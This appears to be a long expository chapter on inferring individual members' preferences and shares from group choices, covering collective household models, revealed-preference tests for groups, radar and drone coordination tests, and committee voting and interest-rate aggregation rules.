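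People are better at discounting a result when it reflects badly on themselves. Allison and colleagues gave students a sham test of broad-mindedness and told them all they had scored in the 70th percentile. The cutoff for being broad-minded was the 65th percentile for some and the 75th for others. Students who made the cutoff raised their rating of their own broad-mindedness by 1.39 points on a nine-point scale, while those who missed it lowered theirs by only 0.18. Other students saw the same score for a fellow student called Chris and raised or lowered their rating of him by about 1.5 points, depending on the cutoff. The students who missed the cutoff themselves evidently recognized that it was arbitrary. They also thought the test was less valid than the students who passed did.

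### Groups that seem to have a mind of their own

People attribute minds to groups when they say that a company wants to expand or that a party has made up its mind. In a related series of experiments, 24 people rated how much each of 20 groups, including the US Marine Corps, McDonald's and the users of Facebook, had a mind of its own, meaning that it could plan, intend and think for itself. They also rated how much the average member of each group had a mind of their own. The more mind they saw in a group, the less they saw in its members, with a correlation of −0.60 across the 20 groups. They rated groups that seemed close-knit high on group mind and low on the minds of their members.

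Real groups differ in many ways, so a later experiment described the same student clubs as either close-knit or loose. For example, the members of a drama club either came from the same town in Michigan and shared a house, or came from around the world and lived all over the city. On seven-point scales, the 62 participants rated close-knit clubs as having more of a group mind than loose ones (4.48 against 3.15). They rated members of close-knit clubs as having slightly less of a mind each than members of loose ones (5.43 against 6.05). Even in the close-knit clubs, participants saw more mind in the average member than in the group.

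Participants also held the average member more responsible for what the club did if the club was close-knit (4.49 against 3.38), even though members of such a club seemed to think for themselves a little less. The experiments measured judgments of minds and responsibility, not of what each member wanted, so they bear only indirectly on the group attribution error. But they suggest why an observer might not consider whether someone in a close-knit group had disagreed.

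Expecting agreement in a close-knit group is reasonable, because people who choose to live and work together may well have similar tastes. In the committee example, similar tastes raised the probability that Ana favored the clinic from 75% to 84%. But living in the same house doesn't show that the drama club's members all wanted to put on the same play, or whether they voted on it or left the choice to the director.

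## When can a household's spending show what each member wants?

Economists long treated a household as if it had a mind of its own, much as the participants in those experiments treated close-knit clubs. Their unitary model assumes that a couple spends its money to maximize a single utility function. Because the model assumes away any disagreement between the partners, an observer can't use it to learn which partner cares about what.

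Pierre-André Chiappori proposed an alternative, the collective model, in papers of 1988 and 1992. Suppose that Ana from the grants committee lives with her husband, Emil. Each has a utility function that depends on their own consumption, their own leisure and whatever the couple shares, such as housing. Together they choose their purchases and working hours to maximize

u_A + μ u_E

Their spending can't exceed their combined earnings plus y, their income from other sources such as savings and benefits. μ is Emil's Pareto weight relative to Ana's, and the higher it is, the more closely the couple's choices follow his preferences. In the model, Ana and Emil can decide by friendly discussion or hard bargaining, as long as the result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other choice they could afford would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

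The weight μ can change with the partners' wages, the couple's income and distribution factors, which affect the members' power but not their preferences or their budget. *Individual-Level Inequality*, a review of this research by Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2026), gives divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market as examples of distribution factors. If μ never changed, u_A + μ u_E would be one fixed utility function, and the couple would behave as the unitary model predicts.

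A British reform suggests that a household's spending depends on which member receives the money. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, explain that state support for families with children used to reach mostly the father, through tax allowances. From April 1977 the mother received a benefit directly, worth 8% of male earnings for a family with two children. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. In a unitary household, it makes no difference who receives the money. Some families also became richer overall, so the evidence isn't perfect. A later study found a similar rise among women without children, though Browning and colleagues find a rebuttal of that study convincing.

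The reform shifted power within families and presumably didn't change anyone's taste in clothes. An observer would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the receipts that British families had come to value children more.

Changes in power also let an observer tell the partners' preferences apart. When μ is fixed, the observer can learn at most the sum u_A + μ u_E from the couple's choices. Suppose they spend a lot on piano lessons for their daughter. The observer could credit Ana with more of the enthusiasm and Emil with correspondingly less without changing the sum. If power shifts toward Ana and spending on lessons rises, the observer has some reason to think that she is keener on them than Emil is.

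But a changing μ is not enough by itself. Chiappori and Ekeland (2009), in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, prove that the general version of the model is not identifiable. One reason is that people may care about each other. Suppose Ana's and Emil's satisfaction each rises a little when the other's does, and compare them with a couple who have the same tastes but are indifferent to each other. Any change that would benefit both members of the indifferent couple would also benefit both Ana and Emil, so whatever is efficient for Ana and Emil is also efficient for the indifferent couple. The indifferent couple would have chosen it under some other μ, so the two couples' spending could be identical.

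### Working backward from working hours

The solution is to find goods that only one known member consumes, which economists call exclusive goods. The usual choice is leisure. Ana's free time is exclusive to her if Emil doesn't care how much of it she has. Its price is her wage, because an hour off costs her an hour's pay. Surveys often record each partner's working hours even when they record only the household's total spending.

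Chiappori's original version has no shared goods. An efficient couple then behaves as if the partners had first divided y between them and each had then chosen their own hours and purchases. Economists call this division the sharing rule. Ana's share is ρ and Emil's is y − ρ, where ρ may depend on both wages and on y. Write h for the hours that the researcher observes and H for the hours each partner would choose given their own wage and share:

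h_A(w_A, w_E, y) = H_A(w_A, ρ(w_A, w_E, y))

h_E(w_A, w_E, y) = H_E(w_E, y − ρ(w_A, w_E, y))

Emil's wage, w_E, enters Ana's equation only through ρ. If he gets a raise, she changes her hours only if her share changes. The same is true of the couple's other income, so

∂h_A/∂w_E = (∂H_A/∂ρ) × (∂ρ/∂w_E)

∂h_A/∂y = (∂H_A/∂ρ) × (∂ρ/∂y)

The researcher doesn't know ∂H_A/∂ρ, which measures how Ana's hours respond to her own share. But it appears in both lines, and it cancels when she divides one by the other:

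(∂h_A/∂w_E) / (∂h_A/∂y) = (∂ρ/∂w_E) / (∂ρ/∂y)

The same steps for Emil, whose share is y − ρ, give

(∂h_E/∂w_A) / (∂h_E/∂y) = −(∂ρ/∂w_A) / (1 − ∂ρ/∂y)

The researcher can estimate both left-hand sides from data on hours, wages and income. That leaves two equations for three unknowns, the derivatives of ρ with respect to w_A, w_E and y. Because all three are derivatives of the same smooth function, they must satisfy further conditions. For example, differentiating ρ by w_A and then by y must give the same result as differentiating by y and then by w_A. Such conditions usually determine the remaining unknown, and the researcher can then integrate the derivatives to obtain ρ up to a constant. But she needs to know how the responses themselves change as wages and income change, which is hard to estimate precisely.

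With a distribution factor she can avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose she has estimated these effects for couples like Ana and Emil:

| Change | Ana's weekly hours | Emil's weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| €100 a week more income from other sources | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| A divorce law more favorable to wives | −0.6 | +0.3 |

The law reduced Ana's hours by half as much as the €100 did, so it raised her share by as much as €50 of extra household income would. It changed Emil's hours by three quarters as much as the €100 did, but in the opposite direction, so it lowered his share by as much as €75 of extra household income would have raised it. Ana gained what Emil lost, so if she receives a fraction s of any extra income, then 50s = 75(1 − s) and s = 0.6. She gets 60 cents of each additional euro, and the law moved €30 a week from Emil to her.

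If a raise of €1 an hour for Emil reduces Ana's hours by 0.24, it has the same effect on her as an extra €20 of household income, so she gets €12 a week from the raise.

Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix applied this method to 1988 American data on childless couples in which both partners worked. Browning and colleagues report that a one-point rise on a 1-to-4 index of how far divorce laws favor women moved an estimated $4,300 a year from husbands to wives. About 70 cents of each extra dollar of non-wage income went to the wife. Divorce laws had no significant effect on the hours single people worked, which supports the assumption that these laws change power within couples rather than the taste for work. That assumption is less convincing for the study's other distribution factor, the ratio of men to women, which did affect the hours single women worked.

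### What the missing constant conceals

The constant corresponds to a real ambiguity about Ana and Emil. Ana may receive €200 a week, or she may receive €250 but have tastes that require €50 more consumption for the same satisfaction at any given number of hours, while Emil receives €50 less and needs €50 less. The couple's hours and total spending are the same in both cases, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

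For some purposes it doesn't matter which account is true. Each partner is as well off on one account as on the other, and a tax change that benefits Ana on one also benefits her on the other. Chiappori and Ekeland therefore call the difference "welfare irrelevant". But it does matter to someone who wants to know how unequal the couple is. Browning and colleagues point out that the basic model can recover changes in inequality between the partners but not its initial level. The difference also matters to someone who wants to know Ana's tastes, which differ between the accounts.

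Chiappori and Ekeland generalize the result to groups of any size. If for each member there is at least one good which that member does not consume, the features of the group that matter for welfare are generically identifiable. For a couple, this means that each partner has an exclusive good. "Generically" means that the result can fail only in special cases that a slight change in preferences or weights would remove. One of those cases is the unitary model, in which μ is fixed.

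What counts as a feature that matters for welfare depends on how much the members share. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, treat every good as public, in the sense that everyone who consumes it enjoys the same quantity. The data then determine each member's ranking of the options, and also the Pareto weights once the researcher has chosen a scale for the utilities. If the members also consume some goods privately, the data determine only what the economists call a collective indirect utility. Without shared goods, Ana's is

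W_A(p, y) = V_A(p, ρ(p, y))

Here p stands for all the prices, including wages. V_A represents Ana's preferences and gives the satisfaction she could get from a given amount of money at those prices, while ρ is the amount of money she actually gets. The researcher can recover W_A, but many combinations of V_A and ρ produce the same W_A. The researcher can tell whether a rise in food prices would hurt Ana after the couple has adjusted, but not how much of the couple's food Ana eats.

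W_A combines what each household member wants with what each one gets, so it does not describe Ana's values.

An observer could learn a good deal about how Ana trades money for free time, but not how much she cares about Emil. If she cares about his satisfaction, she presumably cares about his leisure, which is then no longer strictly exclusive to him. Chiappori showed that the method still recovers the sharing rule, up to the constant, if each partner cares about the other's overall satisfaction but not about how the other achieves it. For a given constant, it also recovers each partner's tastes for their own consumption and leisure. But Cherchye and colleagues note that observed choices can't identify the part of the utility function that represents caring.

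### Spending on the children

Couples share a lot of what they buy, which creates a problem for the derivation. If Emil's raise leads the couple to spend more on their daughter, Ana may change her hours because of that spending and not because her own share has changed. The ratio of derivatives then mixes the two effects.

Blundell, Chiappori and Meghir found a way around this in 2005, which Cherchye and colleagues set out in detail. Suppose a raise of €1 an hour for Emil increases spending on children by €6 a week, and one more point on the divorce-law index increases it by €3. The researcher can then compare one group of couples with another in which the husband earns €1 an hour more and the index is two points lower. Both groups spend the same on children, so any difference in the wives' hours must come from their share of the remaining money. Formally, the researcher takes the equation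 for shared spending, Q = Q(w_A, w_E, y, z), solves it for the distribution factor z that keeps Q fixed, and substitutes the result into the equations for hours. The earlier steps then give a conditional sharing rule, which describes how the couple divides what is left after shared spending.

One more condition helps the researcher infer what the partners want for their daughter. In an efficient couple, the amounts that Ana and Emil would each give up for one more euro of spending on her must add up to one euro. If they added up to more, both could gain by spending more on her. Together with the conditional sharing rule, this condition lets the researcher recover each partner's preferences over private consumption, leisure and the shared good, as well as the Pareto weight. With a distribution factor and data on hours, the researcher can therefore in principle tell which parent cares more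 about spending on the children.

In practice, though, researchers observe many couples once or a few times each, rather than observing Ana and Emil under hundreds of combinations of wages and divorce laws. They assume that couples who look alike in the data have the same preferences. Their estimates therefore describe a typical wife of Ana's age and wage, whose preferences may be quite different from Ana's.

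### Borrowing preferences from other people

Other methods rely more openly on similarity between people. Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel infer the preferences of single women and single men from what they buy, then assume, in the strictest version, that marriage leaves these preferences unchanged. Anything these preferences don't explain about a couple's purchases must then come from the savings from sharing goods and the division of money between the partners. Browning and colleagues report that applying the method to Canadian data put wives' share of resources at 65%, far more than any other study had found, because couples' budgets looked more like those of single women than those of single men. Marriage may change what men want to buy, and Browning and colleagues conclude that future work should relax the assumption that preferences stay the same.

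Later methods need only data on couples and one private good whose user is known, such as clothing. The simplest assume that the share of their own budget that people spend on clothes changes with the size of that budget in the same way for men and women. Suppose that, when couples' total spending is 10% higher, men's clothing takes up an extra 0.3 percentage points of the household budget and women's an extra 0.2. Under this assumption, these increases are proportional to the money each person controls, so the estimate is that the man controls 60% and the woman 40%.

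These methods are popular because they work with ordinary surveys and don't require price changes. But to estimate how much each person gets, they assume a lot about what people want. If Ana cares less about clothes than other women do as her budget grows, a researcher using these methods will wrongly conclude that Emil is keeping the money from her. The methods also don't follow the same person from one household to another, which would test more directly whether her preferences stay the same. Other methods need no formula for preferences and usually yield ranges instead of single values.

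### Who gets what

Household totals hide a lot of inequality. Browning and colleagues describe a study by Lise and Seitz, who estimated that assuming equal sharing within households, as the usual measures do, understated inequality in consumption between British people in 1968 by 50%. Inequality between households rose sharply in the 1980s, but inequality within them fell as women's working patterns changed. Lise and Seitz concluded that inequality between individuals was about the same in 2000 as in 1970.

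Estimating each member's share of household resources also changes poverty estimates. For Malawi, Cherchye and colleagues report a poverty rate of 91% at two dollars a day if everyone in a household receives an equal share. With estimated shares, the rate is about 60% for men, 85% for women and more than 95% for children. Among childless couples in the United States, 11% of households fall below the poverty line, but between 15% and 18% of individuals do.

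A few surveys avoid the need for a model by asking who consumes what. In Denmark, people recorded for whom they had bought each item in a spending diary. The average wife received very nearly half of the spending that went to one partner or the other, but this average hid large differences. Browning and colleagues note that in close to half of the households, one partner received twice as much as the other. Cherchye and colleagues also give averages from a Dutch survey of couples with children in 2009:

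| | Husband | Wife |
|---|---|---|
| Private spending per month | €311 | €303 |
| Paid work and commuting, hours per week | 47.7 | 28.5 |
| Child care, hours per week | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Other domestic work, hours per week | 11.7 | 20.7 |

The partners spent almost the same amount on themselves and worked similar total hours, about 68 for husbands and 65 for wives, but wives did far more of the unpaid work. Some wives may have preferred this, while others may have given in after an argument or never had a well-paid alternative. The survey can't distinguish these cases or show what each partner thought of the shared spending, which made up 79% of the total. Even complete data on how couples divide their money and work would not establish what each partner wants.

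### Do couples decide efficiently?

Every method for recovering the sharing rule in these studies assumes that couples reach Pareto-efficient decisions. If they do, distribution factors can affect a couple's choices only through the single number μ, which gives one way to test the assumption. If a new divorce law changes spending on women's clothing twice as much as a change in the local sex ratio does, it must also change spending on restaurants, and on everything else, twice as much. Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix did not reject this prediction for the working hours of American couples. The test requires at least two distribution factors. Browning and colleagues show that with only one, and no variation in prices, no record of a household's total purchases could contradict efficiency.

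Another test uses responses to price changes. If a person living alone makes consistent choices and is compensated for lost purchasing power, a rise in the price of tea affects her coffee purchases exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee affects her tea purchases. In a couple, price changes may also shift power between the partners, so this symmetry can fail, but only in a limited way if they decide efficiently. Studies of Canadian and Turkish households found that single people passed the symmetry test, while couples failed it but passed the looser test for two people deciding efficiently.

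Cherchye and colleagues add evidence that farm households in Burkina Faso consume efficiently. They also cite a comparison in Kenya, where a cooperative model fitted detailed consumption data much better than one in which each spouse decides separately. They judge that departures from efficiency are usually small.

Browning and colleagues were more guarded in 2010. They found it hard to devise powerful tests of the collective model and knew of almost no tests in rich countries that compared it with other models of couples who disagree. They considered Christopher Udry's 1996 study of household production the most convincing evidence of inefficient outcomes. Cherchye and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that spouses hide income or spending from each other in ways connected to their bargaining power. They also cite work in which spouses' attempts to gain control over resources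 distort what the household buys and invests in, and leave it worse off overall.

Uncoordinated spending would affect estimates of what people want as well as estimates of what they get. Suppose Ana and Emil each buy things for their daughter with their own money, without coordinating. Each stops when one more euro of spending is worth exactly one euro to that parent alone. That euro is worth two euros to the couple together, so both would gain from an agreement to spend more. A researcher who assumed the couple spent efficiently would put the combined value at one euro, half of what the extra spending is worth to these parents.

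Hiding income causes a similar mistake. If Emil hides a bonus from Ana, she can't ask him to spend some of it on piano lessons. A researcher who knows about the bonus and assumes that the couple decided together how to spend it might underestimate how much lessons matter to Ana. Surveys may miss the bonus, especially if one person answers for the whole household.

### A proposal for firms

The theory isn't limited to families. Chiappori and Ekeland mention that economists also assume efficiency in models of bargaining between managers and workers. But the household studies do not show how to find exclusive goods or distribution factors inside a firm, so the following is only a proposal.

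When three department heads jointly set a firm's annual budget, each one's working hours might serve as an exclusive good if the other two don't care how late she stays and the cost of her time varies. A laboratory that only her department uses probably doesn't qualify, because the other heads care about the products that come out of it.

The right to chair the budget meeting could be a distribution factor if it rotates in alphabetical order. It would not work if the chief executive chose the chair for her views, since the change in strategy that led to the appointment might also have changed the budget. A merger would not work either, because it changes the firm's resources as well as the balance of power. One rotating chair may not be enough. Chiappori and Ekeland find that when prices don't vary, recovering members' individual demands requires the number of distribution factors to be at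 least the number of members minus one, so this group of three needs at least two.

The method also suits only small groups. Chiappori and Ekeland show that efficiency restricts a group's spending only if there are more goods than members. Three department heads dividing money among thirty budget lines meet this condition. If a workforce of 500 made the decisions together, any pattern of spending across those lines would be compatible with efficiency.

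The assumption of efficiency is harder to defend for a firm than for a family. Chiappori and Ekeland acknowledge that it rules out unequal information and agents who don't act in their principals' interests, and that it best suits people who know each other well over a long period. A department head usually knows more about her own projects than her colleagues do, and she may exaggerate their prospects to get more money. Asking for money for her department is also part of her job, so even a correct estimate of what she pursued in the budget meeting might reveal little about her own values.

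## Can members' preferences be bounded without assuming a formula for them?

Most of the household estimates above depend on a formula for preferences, or on the assumption that couples who look alike in the data want the same things. Revealed preference methods need neither. A researcher takes one household's purchases and the prices at the time, and works out which preferences could have led to those purchases. The result is usually a range of possible preferences, sometimes a very wide one.

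### One buyer

Suppose that Ana lives alone and buys basket s on a day when she could have afforded basket t. She presumably likes s at least as much as t. If p_s stands for that day's prices and x_s for the quantities she bought, the observation is

p_s·x_s ≥ p_s·x_t

where p_s·x_t is what basket t would have cost her that day. Such comparisons can form chains. If she also bought t when she could have afforded r, she likes s at least as much as r.

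The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if a chain of comparisons implies that Ana likes s at least as much as t, then s was not strictly cheaper than t on the day she bought t. Otherwise she would have paid extra for a basket she liked no better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) sets out Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function accounts for every purchase on the list.

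### Coffee and tea

Now Ana shops with her husband, Emil. In the first week coffee costs €2 a bag and tea €1, and they buy four bags of coffee and one of tea. In the second week the prices are swapped, and they buy one of coffee and four of tea. They spend €9 each time, when the other week's basket would have cost €6. A single buyer would have to prefer each basket to the other, so no one buyer with consistent preferences would make both choices.

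Two people's preferences can easily explain these purchases. If Ana drinks only coffee and Emil only tea, Ana controlled €8 of the budget in the first week and €1 in the second. An observer who treated the couple as one person would mistake this shift in control for a change in taste.

Other ways of dividing the purchases also fit:

| Possible account | Ana, week 1 | Ana, week 2 | Emil, week 1 | Emil, week 2 |
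|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each drinks only one thing | 4 coffee (€8) | 1 coffee (€1) | 1 tea (€1) | 4 tea (€8) |
| They take turns | 4 coffee, 1 tea (€9) | Nothing | Nothing | 1 coffee, 4 tea (€9) |
| Both drink both | 2 coffee, 1 tea (€5) | 1.9 tea (€3.80) | 2 coffee (€4) | 1 coffee, 2.1 tea (€5.20) |

In the last row, Ana's first-week drinks would have cost €4 in the second week, when she had €3.80. Emil's second-week drinks would have cost €4.10 in the first week, when he had €4. So neither of them contradicts an earlier choice.

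If tastes stayed the same, one partner's share of the budget must have shrunk by more than €1, however the budget was divided. This finding about power requires no formula for the partners' preferences. But the shift could be anything from just over €1 to the full €9, and because Ana and Emil could swap places in every row, the receipts don't show who lost out or who likes coffee.

### The theorem for groups

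Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, derived conditions resembling GARP for groups. The main result, as Cherchye and colleagues state it in their later review, is that purchases fit efficient group choice if they can be divided so that each member's part satisfies GARP. Members consume the same amount of a shared good, so the researcher instead divides its price into personal prices, which reflect what the good is worth to each member and must add up to the market price. In practice, a computer searches for a division that works.

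*It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026) gives three goods and three budgets as the minimum data with which the search can fail for a couple. With only two goods, the researcher can always suppose that each partner wants just one of them, and with only two purchases, she can suppose that each partner got everything from one of them. The same reasoning applies to larger groups, so a board of twelve would have to buy at least thirteen goods on at least thirteen occasions before its record could contradict the theory.

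Three goods and three purchases can be enough. Suppose the couple also buys cocoa, and each week a different drink costs €5 while the other two cost €1. The couple always buys four bags of the expensive drink and one of each of the others, for €22. The other two weeks' baskets would have cost €10 each, so the couple could have bought both and had €2 left. In each week, then, at least one partner must have received a part that cost more, at that week's prices, than the part he or she received in either of the other weeks. If neither had, the whole basket could not have cost more than the other two together. But there are three weeks and only two partners, so this must be true of the same partner in two of the weeks. That partner would have to prefer each of two parts to the other, so no way of dividing the baskets works.

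### From inequalities to utilities

Once the researcher has a division that works, she can construct a utility function for each member. For Ana she looks for numbers u_t, her utility in week t, and positive numbers λ_t, the value to her of an extra euro that week, such that for every pair of weeks

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

Here x_t is Ana's part of the purchases. Any numbers that satisfy these inequalities yield a utility function that fits:

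U(x) = the smallest, over all weeks t, of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)

Take the account in which Ana gets four bags of coffee and then one. The two inequalities reduce to 6λ_1 ≤ u_1 − u_2 ≤ 3λ_2. One solution is u_1 = 6, u_2 = 0, λ_1 = 1 and λ_2 = 2, and the formula then gives

U = 2 × coffee + tea − 2

In this solution, Ana likes tea half as much as coffee and buys only coffee because tea is never cheap enough. Her purchases would be the same if she didn't want tea at all, or if her liking for it were anywhere in between. Other solutions produce other utility functions. Krishnamurthy therefore considers a single best estimate of little use and works with the whole set, which can still support predictions about future choices. A group adds a second source of uncertainty, because many divisions may fit and each has its own set of utilities.

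### What the option to leave adds

Observing more purchases can narrow the bounds, but few surveys follow a household through many changes in prices. Researchers can instead estimate what couples would buy at any prices and apply the conditions to all those predicted purchases at once, as Cherchye and colleagues describe. The resulting bounds on each partner's share are often very tight. However, even though this method doesn't require a formula for the partners' preferences, it usually requires one for the couple's demand.

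Another approach needs only one observation per couple. *Household consumption when the marriage is stable* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2014) assumes that nobody would do better alone and that no two people would both do better by leaving their partners for each other.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Ana earns €600 a week and Emil earns €500. Together they spend €400 on housing and €700 on private things. From these figures alone, a researcher knows only that Ana's private spending is between zero and €700. If Ana left, she could rent the same home and have €200 for herself, so she must be getting at least €200 now. By the same reasoning, Emil gets at least €100, so Ana gets at most €600. Now suppose Finn, a single man, earns €500 and spends €300 of it on housing. He and Ana could rent a home like hers for €400. Finn would have better housing and could still spend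 €200 on himself, which would leave €500 for Ana. If she stays with Emil, she must therefore be getting between €500 and €600, a range of €100 instead of €700.

The calculation ignores affection, children and the difficulty of finding Finn, and it assumes that Ana is free to leave. Freer and Surana (2023), in *Marital Stability With Committed Couples*, study couples who can divorce only if both agree, as law or custom requires in Japan, India and other places. They prove that if private goods cost the same in every potential couple, the method cannot determine how such couples divide their private spending. In simulations with Dutch household data, the bounds became informative when those prices varied and partners could pay each other to agree to a divorce.

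Even a narrow range for Ana's spending rules out almost none of the tastes she might have. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* that some set of utilities always fits a single observation, since the researcher can attribute the choice to one member who got exactly what they wanted.

### Radars and drones

Engineers have applied the group theorem to machines. In *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022) consider an aircraft observed by several radars that share a limited supply of power. The aircraft's maneuvers correspond to prices, and the radars' signals correspond to purchases. An analyst on the aircraft's side wants to know whether the radars are coordinating, which they define as dividing the power efficiently, and what objective each radar is pursuing.

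The analyst must measure the total output at each moment and part of each radar's own output, for instance with a receiver that points at one radar at a time. In a simulation with three radars, two dimensions of output and ten time steps, the coordinated signals passed the test, and Snow and colleagues constructed objectives for each radar that fitted the signals. They then generated 100 datasets in which the radars acted at random. The test rejected 95 and wrongly accepted 5.

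Those rejections required the partial readings of individual radars. Three members and two "goods" are below the minimum, so an analyst who had only the totals could have attributed each dimension to a different radar and accepted every dataset.

In a later version for drones, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, assume that a radar measures each drone's maneuvers with some noise. The analyst therefore doesn't have to divide totals among the drones and only needs to check the inequalities for each one. They add a statistical test that accounts for the noise and a way to choose the objectives so as to minimize the worst-case error.

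A group can pass these tests for coordination without coordinating. If the Pareto weights may change from one moment to the next, a group whose members' actions are all visible passes whenever each member satisfies GARP separately. Three strangers would pass if each shopped consistently, and so would three radars that never communicated but each made the best use of a fixed allotment of power. Radars that act at random are much easier to distinguish from a coordinated network, but an analyst who wants to know whether a team planned its actions together needs other evidence.

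### Single people and couples

In their strictest form, the household methods that infer partners' preferences from data on single people assume that living as a couple doesn't change those preferences. Hubner tests this assumption without tracking people as they enter or leave relationships and without knowing which partner consumed what.

He takes a couple, a single man and a single woman, and supposes that the husband has the single man's preferences and the wife the single woman's. He then checks whether the couple's purchases could still be efficient. With three goods and three periods, there are 2,097,152 combinations of purchasing patterns for the four people. Of these, 475,136 are possible if the couple is efficient, but only 2,996 remain if the single people must also be consistent and each spouse must have the matching single person's preferences. He tests whether any mixture of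 those 2,996 could reproduce how often each pattern occurs among real couples, single men and single women.

For Dutch households buying clothing, food and recreation, the answer was clearly no. The evidence from Russia and Spain was mixed. Hubner tested ten combinations of periods in each country, and the result was significant at the 5% level in two of the Russian combinations and about half of the Spanish ones. None of the Spanish samples had more than 15 single people. The evidence also weakened when he allowed for shared goods such as housing and transport.

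The Dutch data also show that real purchases seldom contradict the group theory. Of 605 couples, 598 passed the efficiency test, while only 380 of the 463 single people satisfied GARP. A researcher has more ways to explain a couple's purchases, because she can attribute them to two people and let the balance of power between them change. The couples' higher pass rate therefore doesn't show that they are more rational.

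Hubner compares different people, so his rejection doesn't establish that anyone's preferences changed. Those who live with a partner may have had different tastes all along. Either explanation is a problem for a researcher who uses single women as stand-ins for wives. But if the difference comes from who finds a partner, Ana's own purchases from before she met Emil could still be a good guide to her tastes now.

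Preferences for goods can also change while the value behind them stays the same. Suppose Emil ate out most evenings when he was single because he likes company, and now eats at home with Ana. A preference learner whose predictions were based on a taste for restaurants would predict his current spending badly, while one whose predictions were based on his liking for company might not. But nobody could have told from his restaurant bills alone whether he cared about the restaurants or the company.

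## What do committee decisions reveal when votes are hidden or nearly unanimous?

Committees, unlike households, often record who voted for what. If the members disagree often enough, an observer can compare their votes and estimate where each one stands. But many committees publish no votes or vote almost unanimously, which leaves the observer with only their decisions and perhaps a record of what the members said.

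### Members on a line

Political scientists usually analyze signed votes with a spatial voting model, which gives each member a position on a line. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are deciding how large the foundation's standard grant should be. Ana's ideal is €20,000, Ben's is €30,000 and Chloe's is €50,000. In a simple version of the model, a member with ideal x gets utility −(x − p)² from an amount p. Her preference for p over a rival amount q is then

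u(p) − u(q) = 2(p − q)(x − m)

where m is the midpoint between p and q. She favors whichever amount is on her side of the midpoint. If the choice is between €20,000 and €30,000, the midpoint is €25,000 and Ana is in the minority. If it is between €30,000 and €60,000, the midpoint is €45,000 and Chloe is. These two votes are enough to show that Ben is in the middle. If members sometimes make mistakes, as in Boltzmann rationality, the observer can also estimate how far apart they are, because a member close to the midpoint wavers more. She often doesn't know where the options lie, so she estimates the midpoints and the members' positions together. The direction and units of the line are then arbitrary.

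Party discipline distorts these estimates. Suppose the three are town councilors voting on the same grants, and Ben and Chloe belong to a party whose leaders want larger ones. Pressure from the leaders adds an amount w to the utility of voting for the larger grant, p, so the formula becomes

2(p − q)(x + w/(2(p − q)) − m)

The pressure has exactly the same effect as a change in the member's ideal. Ben's ideal is €30,000, but in a choice between €30,000 and €60,000, pressure of w = 12 (in units of €10,000) makes him vote as an independent councilor with an ideal of €50,000 would. The model therefore exaggerates his distance from Ana. If the pressure makes Ben and Chloe vote together every time, the model also fails to show the difference between them.

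Agenda control can also hide differences between members. If Chloe chairs the committee and calls votes only on pairs of amounts with a midpoint between €30,000 and €50,000, Ana and Ben will always vote alike unless one of them makes a mistake. The model will then give them the same position.

Some disagreements can't be represented on a single scale. Four members voted no at Jerome Powell's last meeting as chair of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States. According to EconReporter's *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed* (2026), Stephen Miran wanted a rate cut, while the other three objected to wording that leaned toward future cuts. An observer who saw only the votes would think the four agreed with each other.

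Tsang and Yang (2023), in *Agree to Disagree*, discuss Jerry Jordan, a regional Federal Reserve president who dissented in favor of easier policy in 1992 and tighter policy in 1994. In the transcripts he gave similar reasons both times, though his votes alone suggest that he switched sides. He said he wanted the committee to follow a systematic policy that the public would believe in. That aim is closer to a value than a preference for high or low rates would be. Tsang and Yang also report that 62 of the 503 dissents between 1936 and September 2025 called for neither tighter nor easier policy.

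### Four rules for setting an interest rate

Only 6.93% of FOMC votes between 1976 and 2018 were noes. A unanimous vote can't be used to distinguish members in a spatial model, so researchers have also studied the interest rates that committees set. In *Monetary Policy by Committee*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010) fitted four possible aggregation rules to the decisions of five central banks.

Under simple majority, the committee chooses the rate that its median member wants. A dictator chair chooses the rate she wants. An agenda-setting chair makes a proposal that the others can only accept or reject, and the old rate stays if they reject it. Under consensus, any change needs the support of a supermajority.

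Suppose the median member currently wants a rate of 4% and the chair wants 5%. Suppose also that under the consensus rule, a change needs the support of two particular members, one who wants 4% and one who wants 5%.

| Old rate | Median member decides | Dictator chair | Agenda-setting chair | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
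| 4.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the first two columns of results, the old interest rate doesn't affect the new one. The new rate follows one person's wishes, so it should change whenever the economy does. We can't tell from interest rates alone whether that person is the median member or the chair.

Under consensus, the rate stays unchanged for long periods because one of the two members whose agreement is needed will block any move away from 4.5%. A rise stops at 4% because one of them blocks anything higher, and a cut stops at 5% because the other blocks anything lower. In the same economic conditions, the rate is lower after a rise than after a cut.

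An agenda-setting chair also leaves a rate of 4.5% unchanged, but her increases are larger. If the old rate is 3.5% and the median member dislikes errors in either direction equally, he finds 4.5% no worse than 3.5%, so she can get 4.5%. If the old rate is 3%, he likes it even less, and she gets the full 5%.

The consensus model fitted best for all five central banks (those of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada and Sweden). Riboni and Ruge-Murcia concluded that the committees share unwritten rules despite their different formal procedures. An observer who takes the aggregation rule from a committee's statutes might therefore use the wrong one.

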